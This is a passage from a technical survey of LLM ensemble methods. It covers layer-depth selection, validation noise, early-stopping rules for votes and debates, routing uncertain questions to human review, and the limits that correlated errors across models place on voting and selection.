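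The next table applies a one-point threshold to the published curves, starting from layer 1. It uses test scores in place of validation scores, so it only illustrates how the rule behaves. The MATH and MMLU-redux figures come from Ping and colleagues, the MATH-500 figures from Xie and colleagues, and the AlpacaEval figures from Wen and colleagues.

| Pipeline and benchmark | Layer kept | Score there | Best score measured | Points given up |
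|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, MATH | 3 | 70.0 | 70.0 (layer 3) | 0 |
| Standard, MMLU-redux | 1 | 61.5 | 61.5 (layer 1) | 0 |
| Standard, AlpacaEval | 2 | 87.6 | 88.6 (layer 3) | 1.0 |
| Standard, MATH-500 | 1 | 75.6 | 79.1 (layer 7) | 3.5 |
| RMoA, MATH-500 | 2 | 78.8 | 82.2 (layer 8) | 3.4 |
| Attention-MoA, AlpacaEval | 1 | 89.5 | 91.2 (layer 5) | 1.7 |
| ReM-MoA, MATH | 5 | 78.5 | 81.0 (layer 9) | 2.5 |
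| ReM-MoA, MMLU-redux | 2 | 66.0 | 68.9 (layer 8) | 2.9 |

The rule works well when accuracy peaks early and then falls. It does badly when accuracy rises slowly, because small gains can add up to a large one without any of them passing the threshold. ReM-MoA gained exactly one point on MATH at layer 6, so the rule stopped there and missed later gains. Tang and colleagues' version uses the best layer tested, so it would have kept layer 6 and missed 1.5 points instead of 2.5.

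The decision can also depend on a single answer, as it did for the standard pipeline on MATH-500. Its gain at layer 2 was exactly one point, so the rule kept layer 1. With one more correct answer at layer 2, the rule would have continued to layer 3, where accuracy was 78.3%.

Stopping early can still make sense when later gains are expensive. Seven layers of the standard pipeline on MATH-500 cost eight times as much as one. A builder should therefore set the threshold at the smallest accuracy gain that would justify the price and delay of another layer.

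To avoid missing slow gains, a builder can test every depth up to the maximum on the validation set, then choose the shallowest one that scores within a set margin of the best. With a one-point margin, the builder would choose layer 7 for ReM-MoA on MATH and layer 3 for the standard pipeline on MATH-500. In the standard design, testing nine layers of three models on 1,000 validation questions takes 27,000 proposer calls and 9,000 aggregator calls. The builder makes these calls once, whereas an unnecessary layer adds calls for every question the finished system answers.

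Ping and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Jang and colleagues all measured performance at several depths, but neither they nor Tang and colleagues compared validation-gain stopping with a fixed depth. It is therefore unknown whether the rule does better in practice than always using two or three layers. A direct test would choose the depth on one set of questions, compare the chosen pipeline with the fixed ones on new questions, and repeat this over many random splits.

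### How many questions it takes to measure a gain

In Zhang's notation, the gain from a layer is the number of repaired answers minus the number of damaged ones, divided by the number of questions N. If c is the share of answers that the layer either repairs or damages, and the gain is small, its standard error is approximately:

√(c/N)

If a layer changes 10% of answers on a validation set of 100 questions, the standard error of the measured gain is √(0.10/100), or about 3.2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 6.2 points, so a measured gain of two points could easily come from a layer that has no effect on accuracy or lowers it. Reducing the margin to two points takes about 960 questions.

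| Share of answers that change | Standard error with 100 questions | Questions for a 2-point margin | Questions for a 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 points | 480 | 1,920 |
| 10% | 3.2 points | 960 | 3,840 |
| 20% | 4.5 points | 1,920 | 7,680 |

A figure near 10% is realistic for small models on mathematics, since the repairs and damage estimated above for RMoA with Qwen2.5-7B add up to about 8% of answers per round.

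The same calculation shows how often a one-point threshold leads to the wrong decision. Suppose again that 10% of answers change. With 100 validation questions, a layer with no real effect passes the threshold about 32% of the time, while a layer that really adds two points fails it about 44% of the time. With 1,000 questions, these rates fall to about 15% and 17%. A builder with a small validation set should count the repaired and damaged answers before trusting a gain. If a layer repairs seven answers and damages three, the gain on 100 questions is four points, but a layer with no real effect that changed ten answers this way would repair at least seven of them 17% of the time.

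*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) shows how erratic small tests can be. One model writes several solutions, criticises and corrects each one over a number of rounds, then takes a vote. The solutions do not influence one another, so this isn't a layered ensemble, but its builder also has to choose a depth. With three solutions from Ministral-8B, accuracy on AMC competition problems was 25.0% after two rounds, 32.5% after three, 22.5% after four and 37.5% after five. With eight solutions, it was 45.0%, 35.0%, 42.5% and 40.0%. Nearly all the published scores are multiples of 2.5, which suggests a test of 40 problems, so a ten-point jump would be only four problems. Validation-gain stopping would have kept three rounds with three solutions and two rounds with eight, probably by chance.

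Random sampling adds further noise, because the same pipeline can answer the same questions differently from run to run. Xie and colleagues ran each depth three times on MATH-500. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 1.0 to 2.4 points for standard Mixture-of-Agents, depending on the depth, and 0.2 to 1.0 points for RMoA. With a one-point threshold, a single run of the standard pipeline could easily stop at the wrong layer, so a builder should average several runs before comparing depths.

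### Why the best layer needs a separate test

The highest of several measured scores is usually too high. Suppose five depths are equally good, and any two of them differ in correctness on 10% of questions. On 100 validation questions, the best of the five will score about 2.6 points above their true accuracy on average. With nine depths, the excess is about 3.3 points. With 1,000 questions, it shrinks to 0.8 points for five depths and 1.0 for nine. Scoring the chosen depth on a new set of questions removes the excess, since luck on the validation set doesn't carry over.

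Published comparisons often don't use validation gains to set the number of layers. Wen and colleagues ran every layered method to five layers on AlpacaEval and reported the best layer's score, so the 91.15% for Attention-MoA is the highest of five test results. Treating every method this way makes the comparison fairer, but all the scores may be somewhat too high. To get these scores, a user would also have to know in advance which layer would be best.

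The problem grows with the number of options a builder tries. *AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, May 2026) tested how well language models predict the results of gene-editing experiments. Each system reads a description of an experiment and ranks the 100 genes most likely to affect the outcome. A random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. To combine rankings from several models, the researchers had GLM-5 write and repeatedly improve a program, keeping the versions that scored best on 218 validation entries. These programs beat Gemini 3 Pro by up to about 25% on the validation set, but barely beat it on the 334 test entries.

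De Brouwer and colleagues traced the problem to using too many models and to data from similar past experiments. They switched to a simpler formula that weighted Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 equally. The table compares this ensemble with its best member and shows the result of using an automated search to improve Gemini 3 Flash's prompt.

| System | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
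| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.172 | 0.157 |
| Three-model ensemble | 0.186 | 0.163 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.156 | 0.145 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the improved prompt | 0.192 | 0.141 |

The ensemble's advantage over Gemini 3 Pro shrank from 8.6% on the validation set to 3.9% on the test set. The new prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's validation score by 24% but lowered its test score by 3%. A builder choosing by validation score alone would have picked the last system in the table, which had the lowest test score of the four.

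Overfitting explains only part of the gap. The validation experiments date from 2021 and the test experiments from later years, and the mix of topics changed. Infection experiments, for example, made up about 8% of the validation set and 32% of the test set. Searching over whole programs or prompts also gives far more opportunities to fit chance patterns than choosing among nine depths, so the gap for depth alone should be smaller. But a builder who tunes the proposers, prompts, aggregator and depth on the same validation questions is also running a broad search, and none of those choices can be based on the final test questions.

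## Stopping early on individual questions

Per-question stopping lets an easy question finish after one layer while a hard one continues, whereas validation-gain stopping gives every question the same number of layers. The pipeline has no answer key for a real user's question, so the stopping rule needs a substitute for correctness. Builders have mainly used agreement among the answers, little change from one layer to the next, or a model's own judgement that the answer is complete.

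An early-stopping rule can lower cost by skipping model calls. It can also raise accuracy if it stops before a later layer changes a right answer to a wrong one. The way it stops can show which answers are doubtful enough to send to a person. Many rules provide only one of these benefits.

### Agreement among independent samples

The earliest stopping rules reduced the number of samples needed for self-consistency. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule that estimates, after each sample, the probability that the leading answer is the model's true majority answer, and stops sampling once that probability passes a threshold.

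A simpler rule stops when one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Its accuracy is easy to derive when only two answers compete. Suppose each sample is independently right with probability p, and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains m wrong votes, it contains m + k right ones, so its probability is pᵐ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ. Now switch every vote. The wrong answer wins the new sequence, which has probability pᵐ(1 − p)ᵐ⁺ᵏ, or ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times that of the original. Every sequence that the right answer wins pairs off in this way with one that the wrong answer wins, so the same ratio holds for the total probabilities. One answer must eventually win, so the two totals add up to 1, and:

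P(right answer wins) = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

| Chance that one sample is right (p) | Right answer wins, k = 3 | Average votes, k = 3 | Right answer wins, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 3.7 | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 98.5% | 4.8 | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 77% | 8.1 | 88% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 8.1 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 4.8 | 0.1% |

The rule stops sampling once one answer leads by three votes. If p is the chance that each vote is correct, the rule takes as many votes on average at p = 0.2 as at p = 0.8, so a quick stop shows only that the samples agree. At p = 0.4, it stops on the wrong answer 77% of the time. With several models, p can fall below one half when they share an error.

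Requiring a bigger lead can then lower accuracy. Suppose p is 0.8 on three quarters of the questions and 0.4 on the rest. A single sample is right 70% of the time. The rule is right 79.6% of the time with k = 3 but only 77.8% with k = 5. Its accuracy approaches 75% as k grows, because it becomes almost certain to choose the wrong answer on questions where that answer is more likely.

More refined statistical rules share this limit. Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSol*, applied a sequential probability ratio test, a classical method for stopping once the evidence clearly favours one hypothesis over another. They reported accuracy comparable to self-consistency with much less computation. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, also allowed for answers that had not yet appeared in the samples. They proved that their rule finds the model's most common answer with probability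 1 as the threshold and the sample limit grow, but that answer may still be wrong. *CITE* (2026) offers a similar guarantee and states that it covers the distribution of the model's responses, not their correctness.

### A million votes without an error

The ahead-by-k rule works very well when p is close to 1. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The system made separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini for each move, accepted the first answer to lead by three votes, and got every move right.

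The formula shows why a three-vote lead was enough. If one sample in 1,000 is wrong, roughly the rate observed for short replies, taking one sample per move is almost certain to produce an error somewhere. A two-vote lead gives about a 35% chance of getting every move right, and a three-vote lead gives 99.9%. Most moves needed only the first three votes, so the rule used few votes beyond the minimum.

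The conditions were unusually favourable. The prompt supplied a correct strategy, the current position and the previous move, so each call only had to carry out one small step. The program discarded replies that were badly formatted or reached the 750-token limit, because these often came from confused reasoning and made repeated errors on the same move more likely. In a preliminary test on 10,000 moves, two runs of the model never both failed on the same move. Even so, one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, and that the method depends on dividing a task into steps where the model's most likely answer is the right one.

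### ModelSwitch

ModelSwitch samples several models in turn and stops early if all of one model's samples agree, returning that answer. Chen, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?*, divided a fixed budget of samples equally among the models and started with the strongest. If no model before the last is unanimous, a weighted vote over all the samples decides the answer.

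The tests used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both since superseded, on six benchmarks with a budget of 16 samples per question. The average number used ranged from 9.2 on GSM8K to 13.4 on MMLU-Pro, and was 34% below the budget overall. Since the first model always uses eight samples, these figures imply that its answers were unanimous on about 85% of the GSM8K questions but only about a third of the MMLU-Pro questions.

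With two models, stopping when the first gives the same answer eight times doesn't change the final answer, provided the first model's votes carry at least as much weight as the second's. The second model's eight samples can at best tie, and the tie goes to the first model. ModelSwitch scored 79.7% on MathBench, a set of mathematics questions, compared with 75.3% for self-consistency with Gemini alone. That gain came from mixing models, and stopping early only reduced the number of samples. With three models, stopping early can change the answer, because two later models could together outvote a unanimous first one.

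Chen and colleagues also found that consistent answers were more often right for all six models they examined. But a model sometimes gave the same wrong answer in all 16 samples, and ModelSwitch would stop on those questions without querying another model.

### Agreement after models have read one another

From the second layer onward, models may agree only because they have copied one another. Most tests of stopping under these conditions use debate, where each round works much like a layer because models answer again after reading one another's answers.

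*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) tests a rule for ending debates among GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. After each round, another copy of Claude Opus 4.6 scores the models' agreement, and a sequential test uses the scores to determine whether to stop. The test was fitted on 40 labelled questions to distinguish useful agreement from other cases. On GSM8K, debates nearly always stopped after one round, so the method was close to a plain vote among the three models plus one call to the judge. It averaged 4.06 calls per question, compared with 15 for a five-round debate, and its accuracy was 97.0% instead of 99.0%, a difference of about four questions in 200.

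On MMLU, the same method more than doubled the cost. The judge's scores were almost the same whether the models had agreed on a right or a wrong answer, so 99.5% of questions ran to the limit of eight rounds without enough evidence to stop. Accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 93.8% for five rounds. The 40 labelled questions were enough to show this problem, and a builder can run the same check before relying on any agreement score.

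### DASE: rule and results

The Deliberative Adaptive Stopping Ensemble (DASE), which Medina (2026), in *Adaptive Consensus in LLM Ensembles via Sequential Evidence Accumulation*, published in May 2026, tracks agreement over many rounds. In the main tests, three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B and two of Llama-3.3-70B answered each question:

1. Each model answers alone in the first round. In later rounds, it sees the others' final answers, without their reasoning, and looks for errors.
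2. The program keeps a marker at position x on a line from −W to W, starting at 0. After each round, it calculates an evidence score g between 0 and 1, which is higher when the models agree more.
3. It compares g − 0.01(W − x) with (1 − g) − 0.01(W + x). If the first is larger, the marker moves one step right. If the second is larger, it moves one step left.
4. At the right wall, W, the program returns the current most common answer. At the left wall, −W, it returns the most common answer from all rounds. It flags every question that does not reach the right wall for a person or a stronger system.

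Rearranging step 3 shows that the marker moves right whenever g is greater than 0.5 − 0.01x. With W at 4 or 8, the position shifts this threshold by at most 0.07, so the rule stops roughly when the rounds with strong agreement outnumber the others by W, or the others outnumber them by W. This is close to an ahead-by-k rule with rounds in place of votes, but the formula for k votes does not apply because each round's answers depend on the previous round's.

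Medina compared DASE with a debate that used the same models and prompts but had no stopping rule. In a second debate, the models shared longer excerpts from their responses. The benchmarks were GPQA-Extended (546 questions) and 300 AIME problems.

| Method | GPQA accuracy | GPQA calls | AIME accuracy | AIME calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, matched prompts | 65.0% | about 30 | 59.0% | 60 |
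| Debate, longer excerpts | 69.4% | about 30 | 59.3% | 60 |
| DASE, W = 4 | 70.0% | about 29 | 59.3% | about 32 |
| DASE, W = 8 | 70.0% | about 52 | 65.0% | about 57 |

At its best setting, DASE was 5.0 points more accurate than the matched debate on GPQA and 6.0 points more accurate on AIME, with about the same number of calls. Medina attributes the whole gain to adaptive stopping. But DASE also uses answers from every round when the models fail to settle on an answer, and the comparison does not separate the effect of this fallback from that of adaptive stopping.

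The AIME gain also depends on the value of W. With W = 4, DASE did no better than debate on AIME, although it used about half as many calls. Medina fixed the candidate values in a pilot study but chose between them for each benchmark after seeing the results, and labels those choices exploratory. On GPQA, DASE's small lead over the debate with longer excerpts was not statistically significant. However, that debate needed to stop after about 30 calls, because its accuracy fell to 67.8% at 60. DASE stopped near the best point without a preset number of rounds.

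On GPQA with W = 4, 81.1% of the 380 answers at the right wall were correct, compared with 41.5% of the 142 at the left wall. The other 24 questions reached neither wall. If a person reviewed all 166 questions that missed the right wall, they would cover about 92 of the 164 wrong answers. The other 72 or so would be returned as confident answers without review.

Much of this separation reflects how hard the questions were. In the same two groups, the most common first-round answer was already right 73.2% and 35.9% of the time. Sharing more text can also weaken the signal. With a stronger set of models, longer excerpts raised GPQA accuracy from 70.9% to 72.2% but cut the share of questions reaching the right wall from 59% to 34%.

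A single model can give a similar indication of which answers are likely to be correct, at lower cost. With three copies of GPT-OSS-120B, two of Qwen3-Next-80B and W = 2, DASE answered 84.5% of 261 AIME problems correctly, the same as one call to Claude Opus 4.6. DASE's answers were correct 98.3% of the time at the right wall and 72.8% at the left. When Claude stated its confidence in each answer, the half it was more confident in were correct 97.0% of the time and the rest 71.3%. The two methods put 37% of the problems in different groups, so a builder might gain from using both. In a larger AIME test, DASE took an average of 134 seconds per question and Claude took 22. Medina notes that newer single models do much better on AIME for far less money.

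### Compute-Aware Mixture-of-Agents

*Compute-Aware Mixture-of-Agents* (Gupta and Akash, ICML 2026 conference site) adds a similar check to the standard layered design. After each layer, the program uses the consistency of the answers to decide whether to stop and which models to call next. With Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, two small models from 2024, it scored 85.0% on GSM8K, five points above a fixed one-layer pipeline, but used 1.4 times as many tokens. Self-consistency with four samples also scored 85.0%.

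The method did not come out ahead in two stress tests. With three copies of Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed pipeline reached 92%, and the list of gains implies that the adaptive version scored eight points lower. In the other test, Gupta and Akash added the weaker Gemma2-2B to a mixed pool, and its answers made the aggregated results worse. The adaptive pipeline apparently beat the fixed one by 13.3 points there, but it still did not come out ahead overall.

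The link between early stopping and correct answers held up better than the accuracy gain. Across the three tests, the ensemble correctly answered 89% to 100% of the questions that stopped after one layer and 0% to 40% of those that used the whole budget. A builder could therefore use the number of layers to pick questions for review even where the extra layers do not improve accuracy. Gupta and Akash plan a follow-up with 200 questions and models of about 7 billion parameters.

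### Little change between layers

A pipeline can also stop when another layer no longer changes anything. In RMoA, a language model already lists the differences between each layer's answers and the previous layer's. If it finds no differences for a set number of layers in a row, the process ends. Xie and colleagues ran the pipeline with and without this rule, using Qwen2.5-7B in every role:

| | With stopping | Without stopping |
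|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.2% | 77.1% |
| CRUX | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| MMLU-redux | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Total cost | $121.55 | $138.56 |

The rule cut the cost by 12% with no loss of accuracy. The 1.4-point gain on CRUX might come from stopping before later layers turned correct answers into wrong ones, but the other two gains are too small to mean much.

How the program detects change matters more. On MATH-500, accuracy was 80.2% when a language model judged whether anything important had changed, and between 76.2% and 79.4% when the program used numerical measures of text similarity. Such measures can miss an important change, because two solutions can be identical except for a digit that makes one of them wrong.

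Stable answers can also be premature. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tested this within a single model's reasoning by repeatedly checking which answer the model would give if it stopped there. A rule that required 12 matching checks in a row saved 32% of the tokens, but in 10.6% of its stops the model would later have changed its answer. In 155 of these 216 cases, stopping early gave a wrong answer where the model would have ended with the right one, and in 16 it kept a right answer that the model would have abandoned. Requiring 24 matching checks lowered the share of premature stops to 7.0%, but also lowered the token saving to 13%. A competing rule that did not rely on repeated answers saved 28% of the tokens and lost 0.5 points of accuracy, while the best repeated-answer rule lost 6.0 points. Layers of different models may behave differently, but this result is a reason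 for builders to check what the skipped layers would have done.

A debate can stall without the models agreeing. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), a debate between two models stops if they both keep their conflicting answers or if they keep swapping them. More rounds are unlikely to help in either case. Stopping saves money, but the system still needs another way to choose an answer, and the question is an obvious candidate for review.

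### A model's own judgement

In Attention-MoA, the model that combines the layers' outputs decides when to stop. Wen and colleagues describe this as a judgement of whether the answer is complete and has stopped improving, but their printed prompt doesn't mention completeness. It instructs the model to output a stop message if the latest round is no better than the one before. The table shows tokens per query and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval when Claude 4.5 Sonnet makes the decision.

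| Maximum layers | Tokens, fixed depth | Tokens, with stopping | Win rate, fixed depth | Win rate, with stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 442,000 | 425,000 | 89.42% | 89.64% |
| 3 | 641,000 | 600,000 | 90.05% | 90.01% |
| 4 | 926,000 | 844,000 | 90.20% | 90.12% |
| 5 | 1,189,000 | 1,061,000 | 91.15% | 90.16% |

With up to five layers, the rule saved 11% of the tokens but lowered the win rate by 0.99 points, slightly more than the 0.95 points that the fifth layer adds at fixed depth. Running four layers on every query would have saved 22% of the tokens with a win rate of 90.20%, so the model's judgement did no better here than a smaller fixed number of layers.

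*Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) also reports that a short debate of fixed length, in which each model read the output of a few randomly chosen peers, matched the accuracy of adaptive stopping with fewer tokens. Adaptive stopping helped on some individual tasks but used more tokens. Almost any per-question rule will save tokens compared with the full-length pipeline, so a test of such a rule should also compare it with a shallower pipeline.

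*Meta-Moderator* (2026) trained a model to decide after each round whether a debate should continue, and to give the final answer. With Llama-3.1-8B as the debaters, training raised the design's average accuracy over five benchmarks from 52.7% to 57.3%. When the trained model controlled only the stopping, the average was 52.3% if a majority vote chose the answer and 54.1% if a language model judged. When it only chose the answer, after three rounds, the average was 51.9%. The gain therefore depended on the trained model doing both jobs.

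### Choosing which questions go to a person

A stopping rule can send a question to a person for review. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B debate multiple-choice questions for four rounds and give a probability for every option. The program averages their probabilities and keeps each option above a threshold. It sets the threshold on labelled questions so that the right answer is kept at least 95% of the time. If only one option remains, the program answers by itself. If several remain, it sends the question to a person along with those options. For example, if the threshold is 15% and the top two options average 70% and 20%, the person receives both. If no option remains, a person reviews the whole question.

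In the last round, all three models agreed on the same wrong answer in 586 cases, and a rule that stopped at agreement would have accepted them all. In 81.9% of these cases, the list did not contain exactly one option, so the program would have sent them for review and accepted only the other 106 or so. Across the eight MMLU-Pro subjects, answers that the system settled before the last round were right between 90.0% and 96.8% of the time, up to 22.1 percentage points more often than with stopping at agreement. According to the paper, this accuracy was higher because the system answered fewer of the hard questions, and the debate itself did not become more accurate.

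Simpler rules, such as a minimum probability for the top answer, caught about as many errors. The longer method's advantages are its shortlist and its 95% guarantee. That guarantee is an average over all questions. It holds only at a round that the builder fixes in advance, so it does not cover a system that stops at the first round with one option left. It also does not limit how many questions go to people. A rule that sent every question for review would catch every error, so a builder should use labelled questions to measure the share of right answers that the rule flags as well as the share of wrong ones.

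## Errors that all the models share

A vote or an aggregator can correct one model's mistake, but neither can do much when every model is wrong. Two measures describe this risk. Researchers usually report error correlation, which is how far two models tend to be wrong on the same questions. It determines how much an average improves as more models join it. The co-failure rate, written β, is the share of questions on which every model in the pool is wrong. Voting and every other form of selection can therefore reach an accuracy of at most 1 − β.

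### The effective number of models

The error correlation between two models is the correlation between their lists of results, where each list has a 1 for every question the model gets wrong and a 0 for every question it gets right. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions, and the correlation would be 0. If both are wrong on 12%, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5. If they fail on exactly the same questions, the correlation is 1.

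Correlation reduces the benefit of averaging. Suppose N models have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, whereas independent errors would give σ²/N. The effective number of models is the number of independent models whose average would vary by the same amount:

effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, the equivalent number of independent models approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 models are equivalent to 1.98 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above two.

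### Thirty estimates worth fewer than two

Fermi problems ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drink. The answers are numbers, so a team of models can average them. Fortuna and Bertalanič (November 2026) analysed 2.5 million answers to 529 such problems from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.

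Errors in answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty such answers are equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.591) = 1.65 independent ones. Thirty answers from the same model, whose errors had a correlation of 0.906, are equivalent to only 1.10.

The correlation is high because each model tends to miss a given question in the same direction repeatedly. If the true answer is 1,000 and a model's estimates scatter around 100,000, averaging more of them gives a steadier estimate of 100,000. Combining 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič calculated that the reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the estimates had been equally likely to fall on either side of the truth.

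All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this pattern explained only a median of 17% of the error that each model repeated across its answers to the same question. Three rounds of debate among five copies of a model reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left the repeated error almost unchanged, so the answers did not become much more accurate.

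A team of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average for teams that each repeated one of those models. But none of 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team that repeated the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. The tests included no closed models and were run with extended reasoning turned off, so errors may be more or less correlated among current leading models.

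### What the effective number leaves out

Effective numbers were also low when larger models answered questions with definite answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority label from 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine models worth 2.18 independent ones. Their vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, against 71.8% for the best model. On two similar datasets, the vote was 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the best model. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the actual vote and a simulated vote with independent errors.

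However, the effective number describes the variance of an average and does not predict the accuracy of a vote. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.41 independent models, but their vote was right 93.3% of the time. Adding three Gemini models and five small open models raised the effective number to 3.83 but lowered the vote's accuracy to 91.5%. On a second dataset, the larger group was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

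A panel can outperform all its members even when it is worth only a few independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt, used to check product labels, was worth about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every individual judge.

### Accuracy and shared providers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Error correlation, by contrast, ignores which wrong answer each model gives. The distinction matters because wrong answers are more likely to win a vote when they match than when they are scattered.

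On the Helm leaderboard, which had answers from 71 models, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time when both were wrong. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each characteristic of a pair of models contributed to agreement, with the others held fixed. More accurate pairs and pairs from the same company matched more often on both leaderboards. The table compares these effects in percentage points of agreement.

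| Characteristic of the pair | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Both models one standard deviation above average accuracy | +13.5 | +5.0 |
| Same company | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| Same base architecture | not measured | +7.6 |

*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. This could happen even if the models don't reason alike. Strong models make fewer easy mistakes, so a larger share of their errors may be on questions with a tempting wrong option. A faulty answer key would have the same effect, because strong models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong.

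For newer models, the evidence is mixed on whether sharing a provider makes errors more correlated. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. *SynthAVE* reports a clearer difference, 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In the Fermi tests, models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others. Choosing models from different companies is therefore a reasonable start, but a builder still has to measure how often they fail together.

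### A vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3%, or about 19 fewer questions, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

In the test, models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a wrong option could collect enough votes to win. The weak models in the pool, with accuracies as low as 57.7%, do not alone explain the result. If the 15 models had kept their individual accuracies but made independent errors, a majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions.

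There were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong, and some of those errors may be due to the exam rather than the models. One question depended on a government resolution that the prompt did not include, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a contested legal doctrine. The other two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, which models tended to avoid in favour of a specific option.

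### The ceiling on selection

The share of questions that every model gets wrong limits any method that returns one of the models' answers. In June 2026, Chen set out the argument for voting, routing (sending each question to one chosen model) and cascades (asking a stronger model when a cheaper one seems unsure). When every model is wrong, every answer available to such a method is wrong, so the method must fail on at least a share β of the questions. If a is the accuracy of the best single model, then:

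accuracy of selection ≤ 1 − β

gain over the best model ≤ 1 − β − a

Chen measured both quantities on 330 MATH-500 problems that all 67 models in a pool had answered. The pool included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best model scored 0.836, missing 54 problems. Every model missed 17 of these (β = 0.052), so a perfect selector could recover the other 37 and score 0.948, a gain of 0.112.

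A smaller ensemble drawn from the same pool would have the same ceiling or a lower one, because removing models can't reduce the number of questions that all the remaining models get wrong. Chen left out "thinking" versions of the models so that answers would fit within a token limit. A pool with extended reasoning may have a lower β and a stronger best model.

Reaching the ceiling requires knowing which model is right on each question. On an easier mix of questions with 15 models, the best model scored 92.3% and the ceiling was 96.7%. Chen trained a router to choose a model for each question, but it captured only about 9% of the possible gain, which was not distinguishable from zero. When GPT-5 mini acted as the router, it sent every question to the model with the best overall score, so it gained nothing.

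The bound does not cover synthesis, because an aggregator that writes a new answer can be right when every proposal is wrong. If it is right on a share s of those questions, the ceiling rises to 1 − β(1 − s). Farmanfarmaian's aggregator was right on 15.5% of the sets in which every proposal was wrong. At that rate, the MATH-500 ceiling would rise only from 94.8% to 95.6%. Chen's paper mentions Mixture-of-Agents in its title, but its proof applies to such a pipeline only when the final answer matches one from the pool.

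Methods that combine probabilities are also outside the bound, and training can let them exploit shared mistakes. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 models and trained a logistic regression on 160 past questions to combine them. The regression gave nine models negative weights, so a higher forecast from any of those models lowered the combined forecast. On 94 later questions, its Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) was 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a simple average, and it beat every individual model. Always forecasting 50% would also have beaten every individual model, with a score of 0.25, so much of the regression's gain may have come from moderating overconfident forecasts.

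### Why pairwise correlation cannot determine β

A builder can't calculate β from error correlations, because each one describes only two models. The following table, based on an example from Chen, shows two pools of three models answering four true-or-false questions.

| Question | Wrong in the first pool | Wrong in the second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A |
| 2 | A and C | B |
| 3 | B and C | C |
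| 4 | None | A, B and C |

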